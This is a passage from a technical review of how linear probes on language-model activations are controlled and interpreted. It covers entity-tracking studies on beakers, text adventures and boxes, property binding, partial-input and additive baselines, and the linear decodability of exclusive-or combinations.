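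Braun therefore compares layers with each other, giving each layer ℓ a weight w_ℓ, with higher weights for deeper layers. The weights add up to zero, so any baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out. But differences in style can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits the reference questions into two groups that differ in style and trains probes to separate them. The model has seen neither group, so the accuracy of these probes shows how readable style is at each layer. The final measure is

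T = Σ w_ℓ (accuracy_ℓ − style accuracy_ℓ)

In simulations, this kept false positives close to 5%. On real models, the accuracy for style varied by up to 29 percentage points between layers, so a correction was necessary, but the correction was itself noisy. Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately included some benchmark questions in its training data, and one of the four results looked significant (p = 0.0075). After Braun accounted for the correction's uncertainty, p rose to 0.0745, and none of the audits showed contamination. Anyone who subtracts an estimated baseline from a probe's score should include the baseline's uncertainty in the test.

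### What beating a text classifier shows

Braun notes that outperforming the declared features does not show that a probe outperforms every feature of the text. The model computes its activations from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A text-only baseline can therefore rule out only the cues it can learn.

Part of a probe's advantage may come from the model's training. A TF-IDF classifier learns only from the labelled examples. If "justify" appears in its training questions but "defend" doesn't, it has no weight for "defend". A language model's training data contains both words many times, and the model may give them similar activations, so a probe can treat "defend" as a sign of the same level. The probe would then beat the TF-IDF classifier even though it still relies on a single verb. More labels can narrow the gap. In *Deep Minds and Shallow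 Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000.

A text classifier can also be too strong to be a useful comparison. On the crossed dataset of fish and hamsters, a classifier that uses single words and word pairs scores at chance if every sentence follows the wording "The fish is in the pond" or "The fish is on the dry path". If it also uses three-word sequences, it can score 100%, because "fish is in" occurs only in safe sentences and "fish is on" only in dangerous ones. No probe could beat that score, even if the model represents danger perfectly. The classifier has memorised the combinations, and it would fail on an animal not in its training data.

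## What the controls changed in studies of entity tracking

Entity tracking is the ability to follow the state of each thing in a text as events change it. If a chest holds only a key and a character takes it out, a reader knows without being told that the chest is now empty. Since 2021, researchers have used probes to test whether language models keep a record of such changes. Studies with better controls support much narrower claims than the early ones did.

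### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained linear probes on activations from the encoders of BART and T5, the parts of these language models that process the input. These activations can depend on the whole text, so the activations at a beaker's first description can contain information about what happened to the beaker later, which would be impossible in a left-to-right model.

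Each text in their first dataset, Alchemy, lists the initial contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probe takes the average activation over a beaker's initial description and predicts the amount and colour of its final contents.

The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Each text describes a room, then lists the player's actions and the game's responses. The probe receives a statement, such as "the chest is open", and the average activation over all mentions of the chest, and classifies the statement as true, false or unknown. The objects' positions change, but the rooms have a fixed layout.

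Li and colleagues counted an entity as correct only if the probe got everything about it right, and a whole state as correct only if every entity in it was correct. They compared the probes with two simple rules. One is an entity-only control that predicts each entity's most frequent final state. The other predicts that nothing changed, so it uses the initial description and ignores the instructions.

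| Method | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| No change | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

In TextWorld, the probe's 96.9% accuracy is less impressive given that guessing each entity's usual state is 81.8% accurate. In Alchemy, the probe on T5 scores only 13 points higher than assuming that nothing changed, and 11 points higher than a probe on a network with random weights.

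Whole-state accuracy is low even on T5, where the probe gets all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases, so it is far from recovering a complete record. If errors were independent, 75.5% accuracy per beaker would give about the same result, since 0.755⁷ is 14.0%. The 14.3% still looks like strong evidence of tracking, because both rules score 0%. But the rule that nothing changed gets most beakers right, and it scores 0% on whole states because the instructions almost always change at least one beaker. A reader who saw only the whole-state figures could easily miss how much of the per-beaker accuracy requires no tracking.

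The probe's errors on BART suggest that it could tell whether an instruction had emptied a beaker, but not what a beaker contained after someone poured liquid into it. It mispredicted the contents of 13.3% of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6% of those that had. Whenever it was wrong, it predicted either the beaker's initial contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%).

### Most of the accuracy came from easy cases

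Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, divided the beakers in Alchemy into easy and hard cases. In 62.7% of cases the contents had not changed. In another 24.9%, a beaker that once held liquid ended up empty, and an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" was often enough to predict this without knowing what the beaker had contained. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases, which make up 87.6% of the data, and 3.1% on the hard cases, which require combining the initial contents with the instructions.

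A rule that handled both kinds of easy case perfectly would score 87.6% overall, 12 points more than the probe on T5. The probe on BART was right about 55.4% of the changed beakers, but two thirds of those beakers ended up empty. A probe could reach the same accuracy by getting 83% of the emptied beakers right and all the other changed beakers wrong.

The division may be slightly too harsh. Some instructions identify a beaker by its contents, as in "the last red beaker", so the model must use those contents to identify which beaker is now empty. The linear probe's limits may also explain part of the poor result. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's activations, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. However, a decoder is a large network and could have computed some of the changes itself. The reanalysis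 did not support the claim that a linear probe can read the results of pouring and mixing, but the probe can often distinguish emptied beakers from unchanged ones.

The controls weakened the TextWorld result less. Kim and Schuster point out that some statements are true in every game, and that always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. The probe on T5 makes about a quarter as many errors as that baseline, and it gets the whole state right 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a network with random weights. But nobody has separated easy TextWorld cases from hard ones in the same way, so the probe's accuracy on the hard ones is unknown.

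In another control, Li and colleagues tested the probe on statements about one entity using the activations at mentions of another, such as statements about the chest with the activations at "old key". On T5, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Information about the chest may be spread over many tokens, but the probe also receives the statement, which names the chest, so it can learn which statements are usually true without using the activations. The equivalent test in Alchemy gave a clear result, since predicting one beaker's contents from the activations at another beaker's description was barely better than guessing the first beaker's most frequent final state.

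### Emptying a second beaker by changing activations

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote two texts that began with the same list of beakers. The first text ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the second text ended with an instruction to drain the second beaker. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first text's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If these activations represent the beakers' current states, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and write a next instruction that uses neither.

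On T5, 75.4% of the instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. On BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

Kim and Schuster object that the transplanted activations always came from a text in which someone drained the beaker, so they may contain only a trace of the word "drain" and not the beaker's state in general. A better test would use an instruction whose result depends on the earlier contents, such as pouring one unit into a beaker that already holds two. More narrowly, the experiment does establish that a later instruction changes the activations at the description of the right beaker, and that the model's output depends on that change.

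### A fairer test with boxes

Kim and Schuster list four requirements for a test of entity tracking:

- The states should not resemble patterns that are common in the model's training data. For example, eggs in recipes often end up in a bowl.
- No single word or phrase should predict an entity's state without the earlier text.
- If the model learns from examples, the test texts should share few words with them.
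- A model should not be able to solve the task by filling new names into a template it has already seen.

The first two requirements prevent the model from inferring the answer from the entity alone or from only part of the context, and the last two prevent it from reusing answers.

They built a task with seven numbered boxes to meet these requirements. Each text describes what is in the boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Any of the 100 possible objects could plausibly be in any box, and no operation simply empties a box. No initial description in the test set differs from one in the training set only in the names of the objects.

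This task tests the model's answers instead of its activations, so there is no probe to learn its own shortcut, although the model can still use one. The random baseline picks up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box. Like the 1/K baseline, it is stricter than a fully random guess, which could pick any object in the text.

Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for boxes whose contents had changed and those whose contents had not. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description, so they did much better on unchanged boxes. Flan-T5 was almost always wrong about changed ones. Only the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline on changed boxes. It still gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. Using different words in the worked examples lowered its accuracy only a little.

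A harder version includes operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which do not name the objects. The model has to track what is in Box 2 to predict what ends up in Box 6. GPT-3.5 was still above the baseline after a few operations, but its advantage shrank quickly as more were added. GPT-4 did considerably better on all versions, but it also got worse with more operations.

After fine-tuning on similar texts, T5 was almost perfect at the task. When the training texts had at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on much longer test sequences, but it did no better than the random baseline when the wording of the test also differed. The earlier failure on Alchemy therefore does not show that networks like T5 are unable to track entities. However, a network may succeed on one dataset without having learned a general method.

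In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes task makes models look worse than they are because it resembles a computer program more than a story. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects between places, and compared the probabilities a model gives to the correct location and a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and they report human-level accuracy from 410 million parameters up. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference, so the models were not just relying on where such objects are usually found.

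The comparison with humans depends on the test conditions. People scored 79.3% when they chose between locations, but they had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, and Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50%. The story questions are also about where an object is, whereas the boxes task is about what a box contains. Locating an object may be easier, since a model might need only the object's last move, while listing a box's contents requires it to consider everything that entered or left the box.

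### What the final token contains

A model that answers correctly may keep a record of every box as it reads, or it may wait until it knows which box the question is about and then collect the relevant objects from the earlier text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes to distinguish these two possibilities, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

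Tang and colleagues first changed the wording of the boxes task. The original descriptions have the form "Box 1 contains the apple", and the question ends with "Box 1 contains the", so a model can find the matching words and copy what follows. They wrote "The apple is in Box 1" instead. This also puts the object before the box number, so the activation at the number can contain information about both.

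They trained three sets of probes on the activation at the last token of the question, "the":

- Global probes predict which box each object is in, or that it is in none of them.
- Local probes predict whether each object is in the box that the question is about.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned each object at all.

Each set had 100 probes, one for each object. Most objects are absent from any one text, so a probe that always answers "absent" would be right about nearly all of them. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on only the objects that the text mentions. On CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing among the eight answers. The local probes reached almost 90%, and the mention probes were also accurate. The final token therefore carries information about the queried box and about which objects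 appeared, but the probes could not recover where all the objects are. The results for Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern.

Comparing the local probes' 90% accuracy with a chance level of 50% overstates the result. The queried box usually contains only about one in seven of the mentioned objects, so always answering "absent" would score about 86%. Tang and colleagues give better measures in an appendix. The local probes on CodeLlama-13B found 63% of the objects in the box (the recall), and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there (the precision).

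Recall and precision matter more when the probes read tokens other than the final one. Tang and colleagues tested whether the box number in each operation encodes what that box contains at that point. Accuracy was 88%, nearly as high as at the final token, but recall was 29% and precision 13%. On Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was 85%, recall 51% and precision 15%. The recall and precision give little evidence that the model updates its record of a box after every operation, although accuracy alone would suggest that it does.

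They also looked in earlier layers for earlier states of the queried box. If the model applied the operations one after another, the state after the first operation should become readable at an earlier layer than the final state. Instead, the earlier states became readable at about the same layers as the final one, and with lower accuracy.

This is evidence against a complete running record, but it does not rule one out. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in another form. The models also often failed the task in the format Tang and colleagues used for probing. CodeLlama-13B gave the full contents of a box correctly in 1% to 23% of cases, depending on the number of operations, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26% to 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91% after one operation. A model may keep a better record when it does the task well.

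### A shortcut in the boxes task

Tang and colleagues then found a shortcut remaining in the boxes task. Each object occurs only once in a text, so if someone removes the apple from Box 1, the apple is no longer in any box. A model can therefore ignore the box number and suppress the word "apple" in every answer.

Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a box, using the activations at either the object or the box number. But when Tang and colleagues erased this information, only erasing it at the object made the model name the removed object again. The model seems to mark the object as removed without using the information about which box it left. Three new kinds of text test this directly. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answer.

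| Type of text | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not contain the object | The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An object that returns | The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

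The first type is the weakest test because an instruction to remove a hat from a box without one is contradictory, and a reader might also be unsure what to do. The other two types have clear answers. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when an object returned, so the shortcut does not explain all of the model's behavior. Erasing the removal mark corrected about three quarters of the failures with two identical objects in both models.

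The boxes task met all four of Kim and Schuster's requirements, and an object's name did not predict its box. But the shortcut still worked because the texts had no cases where removing an object from one box gave a different answer from removing it from every box.

### Testing probes where the model is wrong

A probe that predicts the right state may only be reading the answer that the model is about to give. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* avoids this by scoring probes on items that the model answers wrongly. One experiment tested the final version of Pythia-1.4B on texts that assign six obligations to six entities. The probe found the correct obligation on 95.3% of the wrongly answered items, compared with a one-in-six baseline of 16.7%. If the model's wrong answer is always one of the six, a probe that detects it could rule it out and guess among the other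 five, so 20% is a safer baseline.

This shows that a probe can recover the correct pairing from the activations when the model gets it wrong, but not that the model loses the information before it answers. The paper gives a counterexample with two possible answers, A and B. The model's score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct, so the model always answers A. A probe on the activations might be right every time the model is wrong, but so might a classifier that receives only the two scores.

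To test for a real loss, the paper compared a classifier trained on the final activations with one trained on the model's scores for all 25 candidate obligations. On 193 wrong answers from the last version of Pythia-1.4B, the classifiers were right 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, respectively, and their average losses were almost equal. This comparison used new wording and only 20 training examples for each obligation. Both accuracies are close to 16.7%, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

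The results were much worse for states that change. On the boxes task, probes recovered the state given in the initial description with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the current state with only 0% to 29% accuracy. Alchemy showed the same pattern, but these results come from newer models and a dataset designed to avoid Alchemy's shortcuts.

The result for variables in real Python programs also depended on the baseline. On three of four models, the probes' accuracy was 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% expected from guessing among all possible values. But the 1/K baseline was about 31%, and the probes were not clearly above it on any of the four models. The paper does report success on simpler programs where the correct value does not appear in the text. On items the models got wrong, the probes recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline. Even there, the probes never did better than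 the models' own scores for the possible answers.

### Binding a property to the right entity

Probes do better on facts that stay the same throughout a text. Even then, a probe may detect that a text mentions a nurse and a physicist without determining which person has which job. Matching each property to its entity is called binding. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that must do this binding to succeed.

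The texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method first applies four linear probes to the activation at each token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe outputs a value, such as "nurse", or "none" if the token contains no such value. These probes don't show which person is the nurse. The second step therefore compares the activation at each property with the activations at the two names and assigns the property to the name that matches more closely. This produces six statements, such as "Greg is a nurse".

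If the first step worked perfectly and the second assigned each property at random, all six statements would be right for only 1 in 64 texts (1.6%). This makes the complete list a much stricter test than asking which occupations appear in the text.

The comparison in the second step uses only a small part of each activation, the binding subspace. To find it, Feng and colleagues shifted the activations of two people and their countries until the model could no longer tell who lived where and had to guess. They then looked for pairs of small changes that restored the right answer. If F(x, y) is the model's average probability of the correct country after adding x to a name's activation and y to a country's activation, the matrix of second derivatives

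H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

gives the effect of each pair of changes beyond what the two do separately. The 50 strongest directions in H form the binding subspace. The matrix leaves out any effect that comes from the name alone or from the country alone, which is the same idea as the crossed dataset.

Feng and colleagues tested the subspace by swapping the parts of two names' activations that lie in it. The model then answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. Swaps in random subspaces could not produce this effect without also exchanging the names themselves. Swaps in the subspace they had found also worked in texts about three people, although the search had used texts about only two.

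A sentence boundary would be a simple shortcut here, since Greg and his occupation usually appear in the same sentence, so Feng and colleagues also tried sentences that list both people and then both countries, ending in "respectively". The names still matched the right countries. In both kinds of sentence, however, the first name goes with the first country, so these examples can't show whether the matches depend on the sentence's meaning or just on word order.

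Feng and colleagues built the probes from fixed templates, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. The probes recovered about as many facts as asking the model directly did, but they got the complete list right much less often in Spanish. With three people, the matching step did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third.

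The probes also remained accurate when the text began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, and when Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The model's answers were inaccurate in both settings, so the facts the probes decoded could contradict them, which would not be possible if the probes only read the model's planned answer.

One test uses gender stereotypes to separate the binding stated in a text from a word's usual associations. Each text states the genders of two people with different occupations, and half of the texts go against the stereotype. The matching step was more accurate when the text agreed with the stereotype, so the occupation's name still influenced the result, though less than it did the model's answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) tested a different binding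 subspace on similar texts, including one with a female CEO, and reports that it captures the pairing in the text instead of the stereotype.

The facts in these binding tests are fixed, so the people never move to another country or change jobs. The results therefore support the claim that language models represent which property belongs to which entity, but they don't show whether the models update that representation when a fact changes.

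## Why passing both controls does not rule out every shortcut

If the entity-only and context-only controls both perform at chance, neither the animal nor the place predicts danger on its own. But the full-input probe receives both, so it can still do well without detecting danger. It could add a score for the animal to a score for the place, and one more baseline can test for this. It could also use a combination of the two that is unrelated to danger, which no control on a single part of the text can reveal.

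### What a probe can do by adding scores

If a model stores the animal and the place in its activations but never combines them, the score of any linear probe is a sum:

score = u(entity) + v(context) + b

Such a score cannot get all four combinations of the crossed dataset right. The scores of the two dangerous combinations add up to u(fish) + u(hamster) + v(path) + v(pond) + 2b, and so do the scores of the two safe ones. This total would have to be positive for the dangerous pair and negative for the safe pair.

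With u = 1 for the fish and −1 for the hamster, v = 1 for the path and −1 for the pond, and b = −1, three of the four combinations are correct and only the hamster in the pond is wrong. That gives 150 correct answers out of 200, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%. The limit is the same for the table of four animals and four places. Any choice of one fish, one rodent, one wet place and one dry place is the same problem as above, so it contains at least one error. There are 16 such choices and each cell belongs to four of them, so at least four of the 16 cells are wrong.

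Logistic regression does not reach this ceiling on exactly balanced data. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. Raising the weight for "fish" slightly would lower the loss on the 50 dangerous fish sentences and raise it equally on the 50 safe ones. The same is true of every other weight. Because the logistic loss is convex, it is at its minimum when no small change lowers it, so training stays at 50% accuracy and a loss of 1 bit.

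As with the controls, a random split can upset this. Suppose it puts 42 sentences about fish on the path into the training set and 40 of each other combination. Without a penalty on large weights, an additive classifier then labels only the sentences about fish on the path correctly, and scores 21% on the held-out sentences. With 38 instead of 42, it labels the other three combinations correctly and scores 71%. Splitting each combination in the same proportion prevents this imbalance.

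Any report of a probe's accuracy should include the additive baseline alongside the two controls. If both controls are at 50% and the full-input probe scores 70%, the probe may only be adding up separate cues from the entity and the context. The simplest additive baseline is a linear classifier that receives a code for the animal and a code for the place. A more thorough version receives the concatenated activations from the entity-only and context-only runs, so it can also add up small cues in the wording of each part.

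Models may well store much of a sentence additively. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They approximated the activation at the full stop by adding one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. The sum explained more than 60% of the variance in each of three large language models, and probes derived from these vectors performed about as well as ordinary trained probes. The unexplained part could contain information about combinations of the words, and a small amount of it may be enough for a probe to use.

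### Removing the combination from a trained classifier

Researchers who work with images and text have the same problem, since a classifier may add a score for the picture to a score for the caption. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, start from a trained classifier and compute the closest additive approximation to it. With f(t, v) as the score for text t and image v, the approximation is

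average of f(t, ·) over all images + average of f(·, v) over all texts − overall average of f

For a probe, the experimenter would replace the score for a fish on the path with the average fish score plus the average path score, minus the overall average. If the probe gives dangerous sentences +2 and safe ones −2, all three averages are zero on the crossed dataset, so the replacement scores no longer separate dangerous sentences from safe ones.

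Hessel and Lee first tried this on artificial data in which the label depends on whether two vectors point in similar directions. A neural network scored 99.0%, and its additive approximation scored 53.8%. They then tested a large image-and-text model on two question-answering datasets that had been balanced to require both the image and the text.

| Dataset | Full model | Additive approximation | Most common answer |
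|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The model does combine the question with the picture, but simply adding their separate contributions is still right far more often than always giving the most common answer. Models that read only the question reach similar scores, so much of the remaining accuracy probably comes from the question alone.

On seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as predicting the popularity of a Reddit post, removing the combinations of text and image often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, even where the full model had beaten a linear one. Hessel and Lee recommend reporting the additive approximation of the best model together with the text-only and image-only baselines.

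### Shortcuts that need both parts

A probe that beats the additive baseline must use a combination of the two parts, but the combination can still be a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two purpose-built versions of SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses.

One version of the dataset has three copies of each example, each with a different label and with the premise replaced by the name of that label. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with all three labels, so it can't beat chance. A classifier that reads everything can copy the answer from the premise. A premise-only control would detect this shortcut.

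The other version defeats both controls. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and chose the words so that each pair determines the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

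Every code word occurs once with each label, as in a crossed dataset. But a classifier that memorises the nine pairs labels every example correctly without using the sentences.

The additive baseline cannot solve this version either. The three cells for each label use each code word once, so the total additive score stays the same if we replace "entailment" with "neutral", "neutral" with "contradiction" and "contradiction" with "entailment" throughout the table. The right label therefore cannot have the highest score in every cell, because the total for the right labels would then be larger than the total after the replacement. So neither the two controls nor the additive baseline would expose a pattern that has nothing to do with entailment.

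Real data contain weaker patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, compared with 88.28% for a classifier given the full text. With the noun, the classifier therefore solved 15% of the "hard" examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people in the training premises smile at cameras. A premise-only control would miss this pattern, because each SNLI premise came with all three labels. The pattern may not be spurious, since a person guessing from the word "camera" might also reason that people smile for photographs. But a classifier that relies on it does not use what the premise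 says about the boy.

Feng and colleagues also describe SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected wrong answers that fooled a set of simpler classifiers, including some that read only part of the input. The initial baselines scored 59%, according to Schwartz and Stanovsky, and BERT soon scored 86%. BERT may be better at the task, but the builders' checks could not rule out patterns that their own classifiers were too weak to learn.

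### A combination with no evident use

A probe can find an arbitrary combination even when nobody has added code words. In 2024, a researcher found that language models make such combinations linearly decodable, after setting out to show that they do not. The experiment used Llama-2-13B and the statements about cities that produced the below-chance accuracies described earlier. Half of the statements, together with their negations, began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". The probes read the layer 14 activation at the final full stop.

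One target was the exclusive or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present:

| Statement | Begins with "Alice" | Contains "not" | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | Yes | No | True |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | Yes | Yes | False |
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | No | No | False |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | No | Yes | True |

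This crossed dataset has the same pattern as the fish and the hamster. Neither the name nor the word "not" predicts the label by itself, and a score that adds the two can't exceed 75% accuracy, yet a linear probe was almost perfect. It is hard to see what a model would gain from knowing whether a statement is Alice's or negated but not both.

The researcher then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation, so that a linear probe could no longer detect "not" well. Probes could still detect the exclusive or of "not" and the name. In another test, the researcher used random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Again, probes could detect the exclusive or of "true" and "banana" almost perfectly.

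To test whether the size of the network alone explains this, the researcher shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B. Probes on the shuffled network could still read the name and the word "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive or of the two did not exceed 75%, which a probe can reach by answering "true" whenever either feature is present. The way the trained network combines the two features therefore depends on training.

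Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" before Amazon reviews and tested a different, unpublished model. Probes scored above 90% on the name and on the sentiment, but their accuracy on the exclusive or of the two varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. The researcher reported this with low confidence. A probe can score up to 75% by adding separate features for the name and the sentiment, so these scores give no evidence that the model represents the combination. On Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer and only at one stage of training.

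### Why a model might make it decodable

A probe needs very little from the model to read an exclusive or. If a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A model that makes a, b and their product ab linearly decodable therefore makes their exclusive or linearly decodable too, without computing it. Other non-additive functions of the two features can replace the product.

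The geometry shows how small the departure from addition can be. For the animals, let x be +1 for a fish and −1 for a hamster, and let y be +1 for the path and −1 for the pond. The average activations of the four combinations can always take the form

m + xα + yβ + xyγ

where m, α, β and γ are vectors. If γ is zero, the four averages are the corners of a parallelogram, and the additive ceiling applies. If γ points out of the plane of the parallelogram, they are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can separate them in any way at all. Suppose γ is perpendicular to α and β, and individual sentences vary around their averages with a standard deviation of σ in its direction. If that variation follows a normal distribution, a probe along γ has an accuracy of

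Φ(|γ| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With |γ| = 2σ, the probe scores 97.7%, even if α and β are a hundred times longer than γ.

Researchers have proposed several sources for such a departure:

- **Interference.** A model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present. For example, attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, may have to divide their attention between the two.
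- **Related features.** The model may compute many useful features that each correlate weakly with the product ab, and a probe can add up these weak signals. The researcher who ran the Alice experiment found this the most plausible explanation, but considered it surprising that weak signals would give almost perfect accuracy.
- **Speculative computation.** Early layers can't know which combinations later layers will need, so a model may have learned to compute many of them.
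- **Usefulness.** An exclusive or with "not" may help a model handle negation, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement. This does not explain "true" and "banana".

The shuffled network is evidence against the idea that any large network makes exclusive ors decodable by chance. But a trained network might still do so, because it may store each feature many times over. In a small simulation with untrained networks, another researcher found that the exclusive or became decodable only when the inputs contained many copies of each feature.

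### A network that shows how it can happen

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the interference explanation. Newgas trained a small network with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs whether both were on. The network had 1,000 neurons, too few to give each pair its own.

Each neuron's weight for each input ended up at one of two values, one positive and one negative, in no particular pattern. So for any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. The table gives each group's approximate output, ignoring the other inputs.

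| Inputs that are on | Positive weight for both (P) | Positive for the first only (Q) | Positive for the second only (R) | Negative for both (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network was trained to detect "both", which is 4(P + S − Q − R). The same neurons also give the exclusive or, which is (20/3)(Q + R − 2S), even though its training did not require it. A linear probe can read any logical function of the two inputs, because none of the four columns is a weighted sum of the others.

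Newgas also explains why probes usually work on new data despite this. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for truth only on statements without "not". In that data, a statement's truth is identical to the exclusive or of its truth and the presence of "not", so the probe might learn either or a mixture. The two are opposites on negated statements, so if both were equally easy to read, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% there. In the toy network, however, reading the exclusive or takes weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for a single input, so a penalty on large weights favours the single input.

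The Alice experiments fit this account. The name and the word "not" showed up in the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their exclusive or showed up only from about the sixth direction. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones.

The toy network is very different from a language model. Its inputs are independent and rarely on. Newgas found that when ten or more were on at once, training began to tend towards poorer solutions, particularly in networks with few neurons, and some of these solutions were purely additive. Networks with the first layer fixed at random weights still showed a similar pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the shuffled Llama result unless noise from other features hides the exclusive or in that model.

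### How many combinations can a model hold?

A model cannot make every exclusive or (XOR) of its features linearly decodable. With n features, there are about 2ⁿ XORs, including those of three or more features. If all combinations of the features can occur, a theorem by Forster implies that linearly separating every XOR requires activations with roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. Llama-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features.

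Pairs require far fewer neurons. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to make m features linearly decodable when at most k of them are active. With 1,000 features and ten active, adding the product of every pair raises the number of active features from 10 to 55, and the bound rises nearly 60-fold. A model could therefore hold many pairwise combinations, but making all of them precisely decodable would take many more neurons. The combinations it holds may be more likely to involve features it represents strongly, such as a name at the start of a text.

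### Results from 2026

Recent experiments on small networks show that the effect varies. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports results for networks trained on a rule in which each cell's next value is the exclusive or of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbours' values but were at chance on their exclusive or. After the next layer, probes scored 98.4% on the exclusive or. Here the combination became decodable only where the network computed it for the task. However, the neighbours' values were only partly decodable at the earlier layer, which would also make an incidental combination harder to read.

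In contrast, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a combination of inputs that was largely decodable before training. The network received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit of N at that position in base B. Probes on the trained network predicted B^D, a step in the usual calculation, almost perfectly at the first layer, but probes on the untrained network could also predict much of it. A linear model on the raw inputs explained some of the probes' success, because B^D rises with both B and D, but not all of it. The shuffled Llama result therefore doesn't show that untrained networks never combine their inputs, and experimenters should compare trained and untrained networks on each new dataset.

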